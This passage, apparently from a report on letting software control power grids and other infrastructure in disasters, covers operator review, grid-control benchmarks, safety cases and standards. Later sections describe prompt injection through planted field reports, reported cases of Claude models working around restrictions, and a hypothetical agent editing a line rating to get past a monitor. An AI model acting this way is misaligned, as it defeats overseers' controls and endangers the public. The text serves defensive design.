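| Delegated to the software, with two sampled | 13 | 2 × 3 = 6 minutes |
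| Total | 30 | 29 minutes |

Group approval can let one bad plan through among five good ones, so the plans have to be alike in the ways that matter, such as their reach and the age of their data. Sampling takes place after the software has acted, so it can't prevent the mistakes it finds, but it can reveal a wider problem. If 5% of the delegated changes are wrong and the operator recognises 80% of the mistakes in the sample, two checks an hour have a 62% chance of finding at least one mistake in a twelve-hour shift. That is useful for an error that builds up over weeks but too slow for one that could black out a city in an afternoon.

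### Requirements that can be tested

In the industry survey by Weyns and colleagues, which ran from late 2020 to mid-2022, 91 practitioners explained how they made sure they could trust a self-adaptive system. They mentioned extensive testing 58 times, monitoring with alerts 27 times and human supervision 22 times. Some companies evidently treated supervision as temporary. One practitioner wrote "Human supervision until confident", and another described gradually reducing supervision once a system was live. These answers predate the common use of language models in such systems, but anyone who relies on supervision, even temporarily, can test the supervision itself.

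The figures below are examples. A utility would derive its own from the time available and the harm a mistake could do.

| What to specify | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | At most ten individual reviews per operator per hour | Replay the busiest hour of a past storm |
| Time to regain control | Under eight minutes in 95% of attempts | Disable the automation in a simulator without warning |
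| Manual drills | One restoration by hand per operator each month | Score the result and compare it with earlier drills |
| Authority to refuse | Any operator can reject a plan without asking a manager | Propose a harmful plan under time pressure |
| Reasons shown | The trigger, expected effect, age of the data and main alternative | Compare how many planted mistakes operators catch with and without the reasons |

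Testers should measure the time to regain control from when the automation fails, not from when the operator hears about it. Some trials should also disable the alarms, since these can fail too, as they did in Ohio before the 2003 blackout. Testers should judge the results by the slow recoveries, not the average. The test also has to include the night shift and operators who have just returned from leave.

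In the example of 20 operators, a monthly drill would raise each person's manual practice from one fault every two years to more than twelve a year. Drills on the real network most closely match the real task, but they can interrupt someone's supply. Simulator drills are safer and can include failures that have never happened, but only ones engineers can imagine.

Testing operators with only a handful of deliberately flawed plans does not give a reliable result. Operators would have to catch 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. The flaws should resemble the software's own mistakes, such as relying on an outdated map. Engineers must also block these plans from reaching the real equipment if an operator approves one.

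A reject button alone doesn't give operators the authority to refuse a plan. Koster describes how the authority of TenneT's operators grows as the state of the grid worsens: they can ask power producers to reduce output during an alert and order them to in an emergency. Operators need to know in advance which state they are in and what they may do in it. They also need protection from blame. After the 2003 blackout, the task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. An operator who expects trouble for rejecting a plan, but none for approving a bad one, will tend to approve. The design must also specify what happens after a refusal, since leaving the grid as it is may be dangerous too.

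Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations help most when the operator can check them against other information. An operator who reads "The backup line has room for 1,000 more customers, measured four hours ago" knows what to verify, but one who reads "confidence 94%" does not.

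If operators fail these tests, the utility can give them more training, send them fewer proposals, schedule decisions for when operators have time to study them, or improve the information on the screen. If operators still miss too many mistakes, the utility should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and restrict the software as tightly as it would if nobody reviewed the proposals.

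## Deciding whether a learned or language-model controller may act

How tightly a utility has to restrict its software also depends on how the software makes its plans. A restoration program picks a tie switch using rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can read. For a learned controller, engineers choose a goal and a set of practice scenarios instead of writing rules, and a training program adjusts up to millions of numbers until the controller scores well. The controller may outperform any rule the engineers could have written, but they have no full specification to check it against.

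A learned controller's behaviour also depends on the scenarios used to train it. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) trained a controller on one scenario for a small simulated grid, then tested it on 1,000. Over more than 33,000 attempts, or about 33 per scenario, it got through 965 of the scenarios at least once, so its success rate on a single attempt could be much lower. The researchers add that training on a different scenario can give "drastically smaller success rates".

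Agents built on language models bring two further difficulties. Engineers can examine the list of switching actions that a grid controller picks from, but an agent that can write its own commands or code has no such list. The agent also receives both instructions and information as text. If it reads field reports to find out which lines are down, someone can plant a sentence in a report telling it to close a switch. A conventional program would store that sentence as a comment without acting on it.

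### Learning to run a simulated grid

The best record of learned controllers comes from "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE backed from 2019 to 2023. Most of the leading teams used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns from a numerical reward. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 task, in which the controller has to keep a grid running for a week and may act every five minutes. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which pushes its current onto other lines, and the run ends as soon as any customers lose power.

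The controller can change the output of power stations, which is expensive, or rearrange the connections inside substations, which costs almost nothing but offers an enormous choice. Each line, generator or group of customers can connect to either of two metal bars in its substation. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a later benchmark that grid operators helped to design, give the number of useful rearrangements as

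2^(lines + generators + loads − 1) − 2^(generators + loads) − 1.

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 possible configurations. Each further connection roughly doubles that number, and a single substation in the larger test grids can have more than 65,000. The 2020 competition allowed over 70,000 separate actions. Every leading team cut these to 1,000 or fewer before its controller chose among them.

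Each controller faced 24 test weeks in each of two contests. In one, an opponent cut heavily loaded lines at random times, and there were nine weeks that no controller completed. Almost all of these were in winter, when demand is higher. The other contest varied the share of renewable energy. Teams had trained their controllers on shares from 10% to 30%. Each test week at 17% or 22% was completed by at least one controller, but there were seven weeks at 27% or 32% that none completed. The controllers therefore had difficulty near the upper end of their training range as well as just beyond it.

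The top ten teams in each contest all simulated candidate actions before choosing one, and none relied on learning alone. In the renewables contest, a rule-based program with 200 preselected actions came second, scoring 49.3 points to the winner's 51.1.

Controllers have since come close to keeping the smallest grid running for the whole test period. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) combined learning with a search through possible sequences of actions. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) added a neural network that predicts which actions will cause overloads. The table gives the average share of the test period for which the controllers kept the grid running.

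| Controllers | Test period | 14 substations | 36 substations | 118 substations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues, best standard algorithm | A month | 99% | 29% | 28% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | A week | 100% | 88% | 22% |
| Zetto and colleagues | Four weeks | 98% | Not tested | Not tested |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the permitted actions and the disruptions differed. On the largest grid, Dogoulis and Cordy tested controllers under disaster conditions, with an opponent that could cut up to three lines at once. Their controller lasted about 36 hours on average, and an adaptation of the 2023 competition winner lasted about 60 hours. The results show that success on a small grid is poor evidence that a controller will succeed on a large one. They do not show that people would do better, because nobody gave human operators the same test.

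Marchesini and colleagues also tried to train a controller to stay within limits by penalising it for overloading lines or splitting the grid. It performed poorly even on the smallest grid, and its overloads were more severe than those of controllers trained without the penalty. Newer training methods may do better, but a training penalty only makes an action less likely, whereas a runtime monitor can block it.

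A warning before the controller fails would let a person or a fallback controller take over. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, collected about 40,000 data points from failed runs of three controllers and trained software to predict failure. In 87% of cases, the software correctly classified whether the grid would survive. That may not be accurate enough when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 hours lead to a failure, and the software is right 87% of the time both for those hours and for the rest, operators get about nine correct warnings and 129 false alarms.

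### Tests of language-model agents

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether language-model agents can find a grid's weak points. The test grid has 46 lines and transformers, which make 1,035 pairs that could fail together. At each of eight levels of supply and demand, an agent could check 80 pairs with a simulator and had to report the 20 most dangerous. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average, with wide variation between the eight cases. A short program that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, and random checking found 8%.

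The other three models scored 8% or less. One of them, Command-R, identified 13% of the dangerous pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so it scored 2%. All the agents had a tool for adjusting power stations to reduce the danger, but none used it. A scripted program that adjusted the stations reduced the overloads by about 8%.

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested an agent that assesses requests to connect new power stations and large consumers. In a test on 23 February 2026, the agent used DeepSeek-V3 and chose the right tool for 42 of 50 requests. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, July 2026) reports that an agent fully repaired 17 of 39 simulated grids with a failed component.

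Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, so these scores do not show what agents can do now. Huang, Kapoor and Louise provide a better guide in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (November 2026). They gave several systems 519 short engineering tasks, such as calculating the voltage at one point after a line fails. Half the score depended on showing that the correct answer came from the right study of the right network. GPT-6.1 sol scored 40.8% when it had to answer from a written description of the grid and 99.4% when it could write and run code.

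Access to software that solves the equations made far more difference than a newer model did. Without tools, the older GPT-5.6 sol scored 32.8%, but part of the gap between the models arose because usage limits left 26 of its tasks unanswered.

The researchers' own commercial product got the highest score, 99.9%. They extended its tools when a test needed a study it could not yet perform. Some of their tasks use the names PowerAgentBench-SS and RL2Grid but are rewritten questions with a single answer, so a perfect score on seven questions about switching is not evidence that an agent can run a grid for a month.

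### Planning, advice and control in late 2026

A planning study can take weeks, and engineers can check it before anyone builds or switches anything. An operator has only minutes to check a system's advice, and there is no time to check its actions when it controls equipment directly. A good record in planning is therefore only weak support for giving a system direct control.

Language models have made the most progress in planning. Even there, Rojas and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that agents that can break down a problem and run the right tools had barely reached engineering work that requires verified calculations. The product that Huang and colleagues sell pauses at decision points and requires named people to sign off. In November 2025, the US Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to science and energy, and listed grid modernisation among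 its aims. Tools from a research programme like this are likely to reach planners first, and the mission's announcements do not show that any control room relies on them.

TenneT's GridOptions advises operators in a working control room, but it calculates its plans the evening before. The programs that switch power within seconds or minutes, such as load shedding and most fault restoration, follow written rules. Learned controllers for whole transmission grids are still largely limited to simulators, and the organisers of the 2020 competition envisaged assistants for operators "rather than a fully autonomous system".

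Many telecom operators grade their networks' autonomy from 0 to 5 on a scale from the industry association TM Forum, and China Mobile aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. At level 4, software analyses and decides by itself in selected situations, while at level 5 it does so in all of them. An operator can therefore reach level 4 for routine faults without having shown how its software behaves after a storm destroys half the masts. The level also doesn't indicate whether the software is learned, since software that tunes handovers between cells, for example, can follow written rules.

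Emergency management is at an earlier stage. Nobody has tried the Auckland planning design in a disaster, and the rescue-drone team has not finished parts of the software that divides work between drones and operators.

### What such systems could add

Speed is the most obvious benefit. On the largest test grid, Dogoulis and Cordy's controller needed 32 milliseconds per decision. Huang and colleagues' agent took a median of 14 seconds per study, which is far too slow for load shedding but fast for restoring feeders. If each switching plan needs one such study, ten copies of the agent could prepare 2,000 plans in about 46 minutes, but ten operators would need almost 17 hours to review them.

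Software can also search more widely than operators. Marchesini and colleagues note that operators mostly rearrange substations according to past practice. Nobody can examine every combination of failures by hand, since a grid with 186 lines has 17,205 pairs that could fail together. A conventional optimiser can do the wider search instead of the language model. Huang and colleagues had their agent design grid reinforcements alone and then with such an optimiser. Both sets of plans removed every overload the new projects caused, but on one network the agent's own plans cost $481 million on average, compared with $160 million for those made with the optimiser.

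A shortage of engineers is a good reason to automate planning. Shamseldein cites an increase in the average length of US connection studies from 2.1 to 5 years. During a disaster, there are too few people who know the local network and can act within the next ten minutes. An agent could relieve them by sorting reports and drafting plans, even if it never operates a switch.

### Which objections better models would remove

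Disasters are rare, so a learned controller has little or no experience of the one it will face. More varied training helps, and so does looking ahead in a simulator instead of relying only on what the controller learned in training. When Zetto and colleagues removed the learned guidance from their search, the controller still survived 90% of the steps. Relying on this kind of search makes the simulator more important. The PowerAgentBench-SS simulation leaves out voltage, so an agent could find every dangerous pair and still miss a collapse like the Iberian one. A better model cannot make up for missing physics or a line rating that the storm has made wrong, though it might detect that the readings disagree.

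Language models are trained to predict text, and nothing in that training enforces the laws of electricity. Rojas and colleagues point out that a model's output is worded just as confidently when its numbers are wrong as when they are right. They propose having trusted software calculate every number and requiring each one to pass a separate check before it reaches an operator. The jump from 40.8% to 99.4% suggests that this largely eliminates arithmetic errors, but it does not prevent errors caused by correct calculations on an outdated map. The best system in that test still failed 3 of 519 tasks, a rate that would produce about 12 bad plans if a storm required 2,000.

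Attackers can plant instructions in the reports a language model reads. Newer models may resist these instructions more often, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Engineers can reduce the harm by having a program with no access to the switches read the reports. It would send the planning program only fixed fields, such as a line's number and status, which another program checks against measurements. A false report could still mislead the planning program, but instructions planted in the report would not reach it.

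**Working around restrictions.** An agent that meets an obstacle should stop and report it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four ways in which its Claude models did something else:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have.
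- They worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- They used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and one form contained an invented tip to the police. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact, but it cut web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026).

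In September, Anthropic assessed more serious incidents from its cybersecurity exercises. Researchers edited the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic stresses that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop and never hid their actions. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

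None of these reports concerns an agent controlling infrastructure, and they give no rate that a utility could apply to its own system. But an agent restoring power would also have a goal, an obstacle and tools that can do more than the task requires. For example, if a monitor blocked it from closing a tie switch, an agent with access to the shared network model could raise the backup line's rating in that model and try again.

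More capability does not clearly help, because a better model may infer why the restriction exists but may also find more ways around it. Training might make workarounds rarer, but a utility can't easily verify that in untested situations. It is more reliable to deny the agent permission to edit ratings, safety tags or the monitor's settings, and to make the monitor check a command's effect instead of its wording.

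### Choosing what the software may do

Before granting any permission, a utility should compare the software with the simplest program that does the same job. A short rule beat GPT-5.5 at finding dangerous failures, and written rules nearly won a contest for learned controllers. If the simple program is about as good on the utility's own network, the utility should use it, because engineers can read it.

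If the learned system is clearly better, the evidence it needs depends on the permission.

| Permission | When it is suitable | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A person has time to check the advice against other information | Trusted software calculates every number; operators using the tool decide better than without it and still catch planted mistakes |
| Action after approval | A person can review each plan, or a group of similar plans, even in a storm | The evidence for advice; reviewers pass simulator tests at a storm's workload; the system can carry out only the exact command a person approved, and stops after a refusal |
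| Action within limits | Waiting would do more harm than the likely mistakes, each change has a small reach and people can reverse it | A fixed list of actions; a monitor with its own measurements; a tested fallback controller; trials on damaged networks, with outdated data, planted instructions and goals that the system can reach only by breaking a rule |

In the last kind of trial, the system passes if it stops and reports the conflict. Engineers should give it the same tools and permissions it will have in service, because a workaround may depend on a permission nobody thought important. As with the Maeslant barrier, they need about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Those trials have to resemble disasters, because even thousands of trials with ordinary faults would be weak evidence that the system can handle a disaster.

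Letting a language-model agent act within limits on anything that affects safety would require exceptional evidence. Security agencies in the United States and allied countries advise against letting language models make safety decisions for operational technology.

One system can have different permissions for different tasks. After a hurricane, an agent could read crews' reports and propose the order in which to restore feeders, while a conventional program calculates the switching steps and blocks at the switches protect the crews. The utility might let the agent reorder routine feeders by itself if the hospital and the waterworks keep their places at the top of the list. A mistake by the agent would leave some customers waiting longer, but it could not put power back on a line where someone is working.

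## Building a safety case for a system that will change

Whichever permission a utility gives its software, someone has to approve the system first. Approval normally covers a fixed design. Engineers describe the design, test it and show the results to an assessor, and they repeat the affected checks if they change it later. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, lists what traditional approval depends on: a fairly stable product, a fairly stable body of evidence and people who manage every change. A self-adaptive system undermines all three, because in a disaster it will rearrange the network into configurations that nobody has examined.

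A network with 20 switches has about a million possible configurations, so it would be hard for an assessor to approve each one separately. The assessor could instead approve the procedure the software uses to pick a configuration, and require evidence for each configuration as the software picks it.

### What a safety case contains

Engineers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear energy, air traffic control and defence. Each starts with a broad claim, which the engineers split into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. Suppose the broad claim is that restoration software will not put power on a line where a crew is working. The argument might rest on three smaller claims:

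- The software never orders a tagged switch to close. The evidence is a proof that covers every command it can issue.
- If it issues the order anyway, a block at the switch stops it. The evidence is a test of each installed switch.
- No single fault can defeat both protections. The evidence is an analysis of the data, software and power supplies they share.

Engineers easily overlook the claim about shared faults. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) includes a similar claim in its example of a heating system, whose control and monitoring functions must be independent.

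The case also lists its assumptions, for example that crews always set the tag before they start work. If an inspector later finds 12 switches without a working block, the engineers can trace which claims are no longer supported, which they could not do from a folder of test reports.

Engineers begin a safety case when they set the requirements, add evidence as they design and test the system, and update the case while the system is in service. Calinescu and colleagues quote a definition that limits the claim of safety to "a given application in a given environment". A disaster can change the environment within minutes, so a case updated once a year may be out of date when it is most needed.

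### Leaving gaps and filling them at run time

Calinescu and colleagues developed a method called ENTRUST for keeping the argument up to date. Its main idea is to separate what engineers can establish before use from what depends on the configuration, and to let the software supply the rest. It has seven stages:

1. Engineers model the controller, using ready-made templates for the four steps of the adaptation loop. They also model the equipment and its surroundings, but leave unknown values, such as a sensor's current speed, blank.
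2. They verify the controller with a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach. The controller must never get stuck, for example, and must finish every plan it starts. If it finds no acceptable configuration in time, it must always choose a preset failsafe one.
3. They fill in the parts of a standard safety argument that this evidence supports. Claims that depend on the configuration remain as marked gaps.
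4. They assemble the controller. A tested interpreter runs the verified models directly, so nobody has to translate them into program code and risk adding mistakes.
5. They install the system, preferably in its failsafe configuration.
6. In operation, the controller measures the missing values, calculates which configurations would meet the requirements and switches to the best one.
7. It puts the results of that calculation into the gaps and stores the completed argument.

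Auditors can later read the argument for every configuration the system has used. If they have time, operators can consult the newest version before endorsing a major change.

### Choosing a configuration by its computed risk

The calculation in the sixth stage uses probabilistic model checking. The software models the system as a set of states with a probability for each move between them, then calculates how likely the system is to end in a bad state.

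Suppose a control centre has to send an order to a floodgate over a damaged network. It can use a radio link, a satellite link or both at once. On either link, 20% of attempts arrive garbled and the sender tries again. The radio link drops for good on 4% of attempts and the satellite link on 0.4%. Let x be the chance that the radio never delivers the order. Either the link drops at once, or the message is garbled and the sender is back where it started, so

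x = 0.04 + 0.20x, which gives x = 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5%.

The same equation gives a failure probability of 0.5% for the satellite link. If the links fail independently, both fail in 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.025% of cases. Each link needs 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 attempts on average. If each attempt uses 4 units of battery energy by radio and 20 by satellite, radio uses 5 units on average and satellite uses 25.

| Configuration | Energy used | Chance of failure at first | Chance of failure after the satellite link worsens |
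|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Satellite | 25 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Both | 30 | 0.025% | 0.1% |

If at most 1% of orders may fail, the software picks the satellite because it is the cheapest configuration that meets this limit. When heavy rain gives the satellite a 1.6% chance of dropping on each attempt, the satellite alone no longer meets the limit, and the software switches to both links. A real model may have thousands of states, and the model checker solves the equations for all of them together.

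The answer is exact for the model, but the probabilities in the model are estimates. If the 0.4% comes from three dropped links in 750 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high. The satellite's chance of failure would then be about 1.5%, and the software's original choice would break the requirement. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) is part of ongoing work on learning such probabilities from a running system.

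### The two trials of ENTRUST

Calinescu and colleagues tried ENTRUST on a simulated underwater vehicle that measures the ocean and on a prototype of a currency-trading service.

| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum performance | 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres | 90% of runs succeed |
| Limit | 120 joules for the sensors per 10 metres | 5 seconds of response time per run |
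| Choice among configurations that pass | Lowest weighted sum of energy and travel time | Lowest weighted sum of price and response time |
| If the software finds none within 2 seconds | Stop the vehicle | Place no order |
| Configurations compared | 147 | 64 |
| Time to verify one configuration | Under 10 milliseconds | Under 30 milliseconds |
| Time to verify all of them | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

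In one test, the vehicle's third sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. The controller switched on the first sensor, switched off the third and raised the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. If the vehicle had kept its old configuration, it would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The researchers also ran 120 experiments with random energy costs and priorities. The controller found an acceptable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

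Verifying the controller before use took less than 12 minutes for each property, which is fast enough. Verification during operation is harder to scale up because the number of configurations grows exponentially. The trading service chose between two suppliers for each of six tasks. With three suppliers for each, it would have 729 configurations, and checking them at 30 milliseconds each would take about 22 seconds, well over its two-second limit. Checking a million switch settings at 10 milliseconds each would take almost three hours. Calinescu and colleagues consider their tools suitable for up to a few hundred configurations, and expect methods that reuse earlier results to raise that number. A utility could also give the software a shortlist, as TenneT does with its operators.

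ENTRUST also assumes that the equipment works correctly and obeys the controller's commands, and that the requirements are correct and complete. Other safety arguments have to establish these points. A storm can make the first assumption false, and the Auckland planning example, in which someone entered the wrong number of staff, shows how easily requirements can be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they had not tested the method in real-world conditions, which they would need to do before approaching a regulator.

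Both trials also had a simple failsafe, because a vehicle can stop and a trader can skip an order. For a power grid, the failsafe configuration would have to be a reduced service, and engineers would have to show that the damaged network can still reach it. They can use ENTRUST to prove that the controller will select that configuration, but not that enough equipment will survive to run it.

### Later work on changing safety cases

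Several later projects try to connect the argument more closely to the running system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a case that evolves with an autonomous system. It also describes an earlier method, ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a case that an update affects and uses the cost of new evidence to decide what to renew first. A utility that replaced its load forecasts, for example, would not have to retest every switch.

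*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) suggests allowing a change only if the safety case is updated first. If the software cannot produce evidence that a new configuration is safe, the change does not go ahead. This is stricter than recording a justification afterwards, but during a cascade of failures the old configuration may be more dangerous than an unproven new one. The rule therefore needs an exception that switches the system to its fallback when there is too little evidence that either configuration is safe.

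Researchers have also begun to apply these methods to language models. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), which cites ENTRUST, aims to attach computed probabilities to plans that such models write. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of three obstacles to keeping a case current for AI that changes continuously: too much incoming evidence, the computation needed to revise arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards and tools. For an infrastructure operator, a storm may also cut off the data that the case needs.

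### Safety integrity levels

Assessors also need to know how reliable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. For functions that are rarely needed, the levels limit the average chance of failure per demand, or each time the function has to act. Level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For functions that work continuously, the levels set limits per hour instead.

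The required level depends on the risk. Suppose a valley would flood once every five years without an automatic gate, and the authorities accept one flood in 10,000 years. The gate may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, so it must meet level 3.

Equipment wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. The standard therefore prescribes stricter development methods for software at higher levels, and a level 3 label reflects those methods rather than a measured failure rate. The current edition, from 2010, recommends against dynamic reconfiguration at levels 2 to 4. The term here means moving a safety system's own software to other hardware after a fault, so this does not rule out software that reconfigures a power grid. But engineers who want the protective software itself to adapt need a strong justification.

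A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. IEC registered the final text of its software part on 1 June 2026. Among other changes, the new edition clarifies when and how to use formal methods, such as mathematical proof, throughout the software's life.

### International guidance on AI and handover

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) offers guidance on AI in safety functions. It notes that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It also warns that if a model keeps learning, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

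TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody knew a sufficient set of methods when the report appeared. The guidance also distinguishes how people use the AI:

- Level A: the AI is part of a safety-related system in operation.
- Level B: engineers use it only to develop such a system.
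- Level C: it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: engineers have separated it so well that it cannot affect the safety function.

In the example classification reproduced in Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, only Level D permits learning during operation. A learned planner behind a runtime monitor belongs at Level C, because the guidance places AI there if it changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If the planner proposes two unsafe commands a year, one gets through every 500 years on average. If learning raises that to 200 a year, one gets through every five years with the same monitor. The safety case therefore has to limit the planner's error rate as well as the monitor's.

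The same guidance recommends architectures with a simple backup or a supervisor that enforces limits, much like Simplex. It also cautions that a human supervisor can add risk. In its example, a driver who doesn't know the road is icy takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious. An operator might likewise override software that is limiting its actions for a reason the screen does not show.

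ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, covers the handover of control. It requires a system to show its state to whoever controls it and to accept and carry out their instructions. In a handover, one controller releases the controls and another takes them, and the safety case needs evidence for both steps. In the rescue-drone team's crash, the pilot had taken control but the autopilot had not fully released it. Under TS 8200, designers should also consider the time and effort a handover takes, and uncertainty on both sides.

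The specification classifies a system as out of control, and therefore unsafe, if it cannot receive or execute instructions, for example because communication is interrupted. A floodgate that has lost its communication link would therefore count as unsafe even while it correctly follows an order that people agreed on beforehand. For infrastructure that must keep running without contact, it is more useful to treat disconnection as a separate operating state with its own claims and tests.

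TS 8200 is still in its first edition. A three-part series with the same title as TR 5469, TS 22440, is in preparation. Part 1 contains requirements to use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period for its draft closed on 11 April 2026.

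### Why testing cannot settle the matter

A utility might hope to avoid these arguments by simply testing the system until everyone trusts it. If the software fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it gets through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands fail, the utility needs

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 3,000 demands without a single failure, ten times as many as a claim of 1 in 100. If one fails, the total rises to about 4,700. And 1 in 1,000 is only the least strict end of level 3.

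No disaster record covers 3,000 demands. Even a hundred utilities with three severe storms a year each would need a decade to collect that many, and they would all have to run the same unchanged software on similar networks.

Counting routine faults raises the total without showing how the software performs in disasters. Suppose it has handled 2,970 routine faults and 30 severe storms without failing. Those 3,000 demands support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for that mix, but the storms alone show only that the failure rate in storms is probably below 9.5%. A system that changes itself needs even more evidence. If each of the trading service's 64 configurations needed its own record of 3,000 demands, the total would be 192,000.

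### What can stand in for missing disasters

Engineers fill the gap with other kinds of evidence, each with a different blind spot.

| Method | What it adds | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of storms, including ones too dangerous to stage | Physics and interactions that the simulator leaves out |
| Equipment-in-the-loop tests | The real delays and quirks of devices connected to a simulated network | The rest of the network, and damage to the devices' surroundings |
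| Fault injection | The response to failures that engineers cause on purpose, alone or together | Failures that nobody thought of causing |
| Formal proof | Every state of the model, including ones no test would reach | Wrong requirements, and differences between the model and reality |

A computer can simulate 3,000 storms in an afternoon, but the simulated system's failure rate may not match the real one's. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 advises engineers to check, before they rely on a simulator, that it suits the purpose, can reveal the faults they are looking for, is programmed correctly and produces results that match measurements. Validation covers only the intended use, so if engineers exclude night operation, for instance, nobody will check how the simulator represents sensors in the dark.

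The guidance also recommends running the same scenarios with a model of the controller, then with its actual software and finally with its hardware. A difference between the results points to an error in at least one version. Hardware tests are particularly good at exposing delays. If a simulator's delays are wrong by a tenth of a second, a voltage control could pass in simulation but act too late to keep power plants connected.

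Fault injection should include bad information as well as broken equipment. Engineers can feed the software an old map, freeze a meter at its last value or cut the link halfway through a handover. Combinations of faults matter too, but 100 faults form 161,700 possible groups of three, so engineers have to choose which to try.

Formal proof covers every combination in the model, so it is the strongest evidence for a well-defined component such as a runtime monitor. But it only shows that a system meets its specification. The designers of the Iberian load-shedding scheme could have proved that it would do exactly what they specified, and the grid would still have collapsed.

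### Events outside the model

All four methods share the weakness that engineers have to imagine an event before they can simulate, inject or model it. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let u be the chance that a disaster falls outside the model, f the chance of failure if it does, and m the computed chance of failure inside the model. The true chance of failure is

u × f + (1 − u) × m.

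In the floodgate example, the model gave a failure rate of 0.1% with both links. Suppose both links draw power from one battery, which the model omits and which has a 3% chance of failing in the storm. The true failure rate is then 3.1%, three times the permitted maximum. Even if the links never failed, the rate would still be 3%. Beyond a certain point, proving more about the model adds almost nothing, and engineers do better to look for what the model has left out.

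Nobody can reliably calculate u for disasters that nobody has imagined. A reassessment of the Maeslant barrier raised its estimated failure rate a hundredfold, which is a reason to be wary of small computed values. But engineers can give the software a way to detect when its model no longer fits. If the model is right that 0.1% of messages will fail, the chance of two failures in ten test messages is about 1 in 22,000. After such a result, the software can infer that something is wrong, even without information about the battery, and switch from the model to a fallback that needs fewer assumptions.

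This protects only against surprises that show up in the measurements early enough to act on. The safety case should therefore state which events it excludes, and utilities should prepare for some of them in ways that do not depend on the software, such as by keeping a crew that can open the gate by hand.

### Do safety cases confirm what people already believe?

Critics of safety cases, including Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argue that asking writers to show that a system is safe encourages them to collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest. The 2006 crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, supports this argument. The official inquiry found that those involved in preparing the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

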